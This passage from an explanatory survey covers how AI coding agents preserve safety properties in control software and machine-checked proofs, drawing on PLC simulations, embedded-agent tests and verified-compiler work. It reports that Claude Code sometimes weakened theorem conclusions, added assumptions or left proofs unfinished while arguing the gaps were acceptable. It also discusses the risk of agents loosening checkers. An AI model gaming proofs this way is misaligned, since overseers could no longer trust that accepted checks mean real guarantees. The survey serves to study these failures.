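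Nine developers also used the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. When asked which tool they used most, they chose `verify` four times and the other two tools three times each, a difference too small to show a preference. One developer said the code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

### Control code in simulated equipment

Running the code can reveal failures that pattern checkers miss. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs for industrial controllers, the computers that read sensors and drive motors, conveyors and grippers. After each cycle of the program, a simulator updated the state of the simulated equipment and sent back new sensor readings. The 100 tasks had 473 variations, such as equipment that responds more slowly.

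In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. A safe program waits for a sensor to confirm the grip before raising the lift.

Kim and colleagues scored task completion and safety separately, because a program can finish its task and still make a prohibited movement on the way. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

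| Difficulty | Motion tasks completed (%) | Motion runs with a safety violation (%) | Handling tasks completed (%) | Handling runs with a safety violation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 73.3 | 1.7 | 97.8 | 0 |
| Medium | 75.6 | 7.1 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Hard | 16.0 | 65.1 | 27.9 | 32.2 |

In the hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment, so the program has to keep them from interfering with each other. The sharp rise in violations suggests that models have more trouble with safety rules that span several jobs than with rules inside a single function.

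These models wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback. A coding agent might do better, although four workflows that added checking and revision to GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. In one workflow, the program and the properties used to check it shared a mistake. Both required the gripper to wait for confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before letting go, but that confirmation could come only after release. The program passed its checks and then waited forever. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulator with measurements from real equipment.

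*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could run and revise their work. The agents wrote control software for a simulated microcontroller in five tasks. In one task, the software controlled a pressure vessel and had to keep the vent open until it had valid pressure and door readings, and never run the compressor with the vent open.

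When the agents had to decide for themselves whether their work was ready, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, including all three on the pressure vessel. GPT-5.4-mini passed 8. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 4, but it passed 10 of 15 when it received details of the hidden tests it had failed. This fits the results on web and systems software, where agents could often repair a violation once a checker had located it. García-Carrasco and colleagues counted a run as a pass only if the software met both its functional and safety requirements, so the results do not show how many failures were dangerous.

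### What a machine-checked proof protects

A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose, but a proof can cover every possible input. The programmer states the property as a theorem in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports preliminary experiments that applied formal proof and MISRA C checks to model-written code for two vehicle modules. For the infusion pump, a simplified dose limit might look like this in Lean:

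```lean
def maxDose : Nat := 50

def deliver (requested : Nat) : Nat :=
  if requested ≤ maxDose then requested else 0    -- the guard

theorem never_over_limit (requested : Nat) :
    deliver requested ≤ maxDose := by
  unfold deliver
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.zero_le _
```

If an agent deletes the comparison, `deliver` returns any requested dose. The theorem is then false, so the old proof fails and no valid new one exists. Proof is the strongest form of preservation because the protection holds even if nobody thought to test a dose of 60.

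However, the theorem does not rule out every dangerous edit. If the agent raises `maxDose` to 500, the same proof still passes, because the theorem only guarantees that doses stay within `maxDose`, whatever its value. The theorem also does not apply to a new function that drives the motor without calling `deliver`.

Edits that preserve a program's behaviour can also break its proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 changes to small Lean programs and used Lean to confirm that each one preserved the program's behaviour. They ran the original proofs on the changed programs. When the change moved a function's whole body into a helper function, 2.2 percent of the reference proofs and 10 to 25 percent of the proofs written by three specialised models still passed.

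In the pump example, the proof would fail after such a move because `unfold deliver` would reveal only a call to the helper, and `split` would have no `if` to work on. The repair is often small. When Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to one proof step, it fixed 109 of 139 failures. A failed proof therefore does not show that an edit removed a guard. Agents will also often have to repair proofs, and a team needs to know whether they repair the proof or weaken the theorem.

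### Repairing code and proofs together

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, under Rinard's supervision, built a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness in 34 days. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one could remove a guard from a correct program. When a proof was difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and argued that the gap was acceptable. A team that checked only whether Lean, the proof checker, accepted the file could miss a weakened conclusion or an added assumption.

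In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) later used random tests to find remaining problems in Axon and had agents repair them.

| Part of the compiler | How the tests found problems | Repairs | Repairs that required new proof work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model of the processor, and the code that prints instructions | Run the same instructions in the model and on the real processor, then compare the results | 5 | 1 |
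| Optimizations and their checker | Compile random programs and record every optimization that the checker rejects | 14 | 8 |
| Code that reads and prints source programs | Print a random program, read it back and compare | 4 | 0 |

The second row is the closest to a refactoring, because an optimization rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does. Each time Axon optimizes a program, it also produces a certificate, a detailed argument that the new version behaves like the old one. If a checker, itself proved correct, rejects the certificate, Axon discards the optimization. In one case, an optimization put two values in the same register, so one overwrote the other. The checker rejected the certificate, and the error never reached the compiled program.

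Eight of the 14 repairs changed the checker, mostly because it had rejected valid certificates. The agent also had to prove again that the checker accepts only correct optimizations, which guards against the normal risk of letting an agent loosen a checker. The largest of these repairs added 31 lines of code and 196 lines of proof, took 79 minutes and cost about $44.

The agents repaired every problem that the tests found, and further rounds of random tests found no more. Rinard also read the repairs and found no sign that the agents had written them only to satisfy the tests. But Axon compiles a small language, and compilers are among the best-understood kinds of software. An agent may find it much harder to prove properties of the software in an insulin pump or a braking system, where the correct behaviour depends on the patient or the road.

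### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

Some of Axon's defects were in the assumptions behind its proofs. The model of the processor ordered negative floating-point numbers incorrectly, so the proofs were valid for a processor that behaved differently from the real one. In another case, the compiler used a register that macOS reserves. An ordinary test caught this error, but a proof could easily have missed it because the model described the hardware and not the operating system's rules. Rinard had looked over the roughly 700 lines that define Axon's source language and the processor, but had not audited them rigorously.

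*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes work on the proof of CertiGC, an existing garbage collector (a program that frees memory other software no longer needs). The original proof assumed that there were no pointers from older objects to newer ones. That became false when developers extended the collector to support programs that create such pointers. Codex proposed assuming instead that the collector has a record of every such pointer, and Wang accepted this after reviewing what it meant.

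Rocq accepted the repaired main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification connecting the theorem to the C code still contained the old assumption from the earlier proof. The new proof was valid, but its guarantee for the C code excluded the programs that the extension was meant to support. Rocq's kernel could not have detected the problem because every step followed from what the specification assumed.

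Wang let Codex add or change supporting lemmas freely, but required discussion before it changed a definition and evidence from the source program before it added a precondition. In the pump example, a similar rule would let an agent rewrite the proof of `never_over_limit` but require a person to approve any change to the theorem's statement or to `maxDose`.
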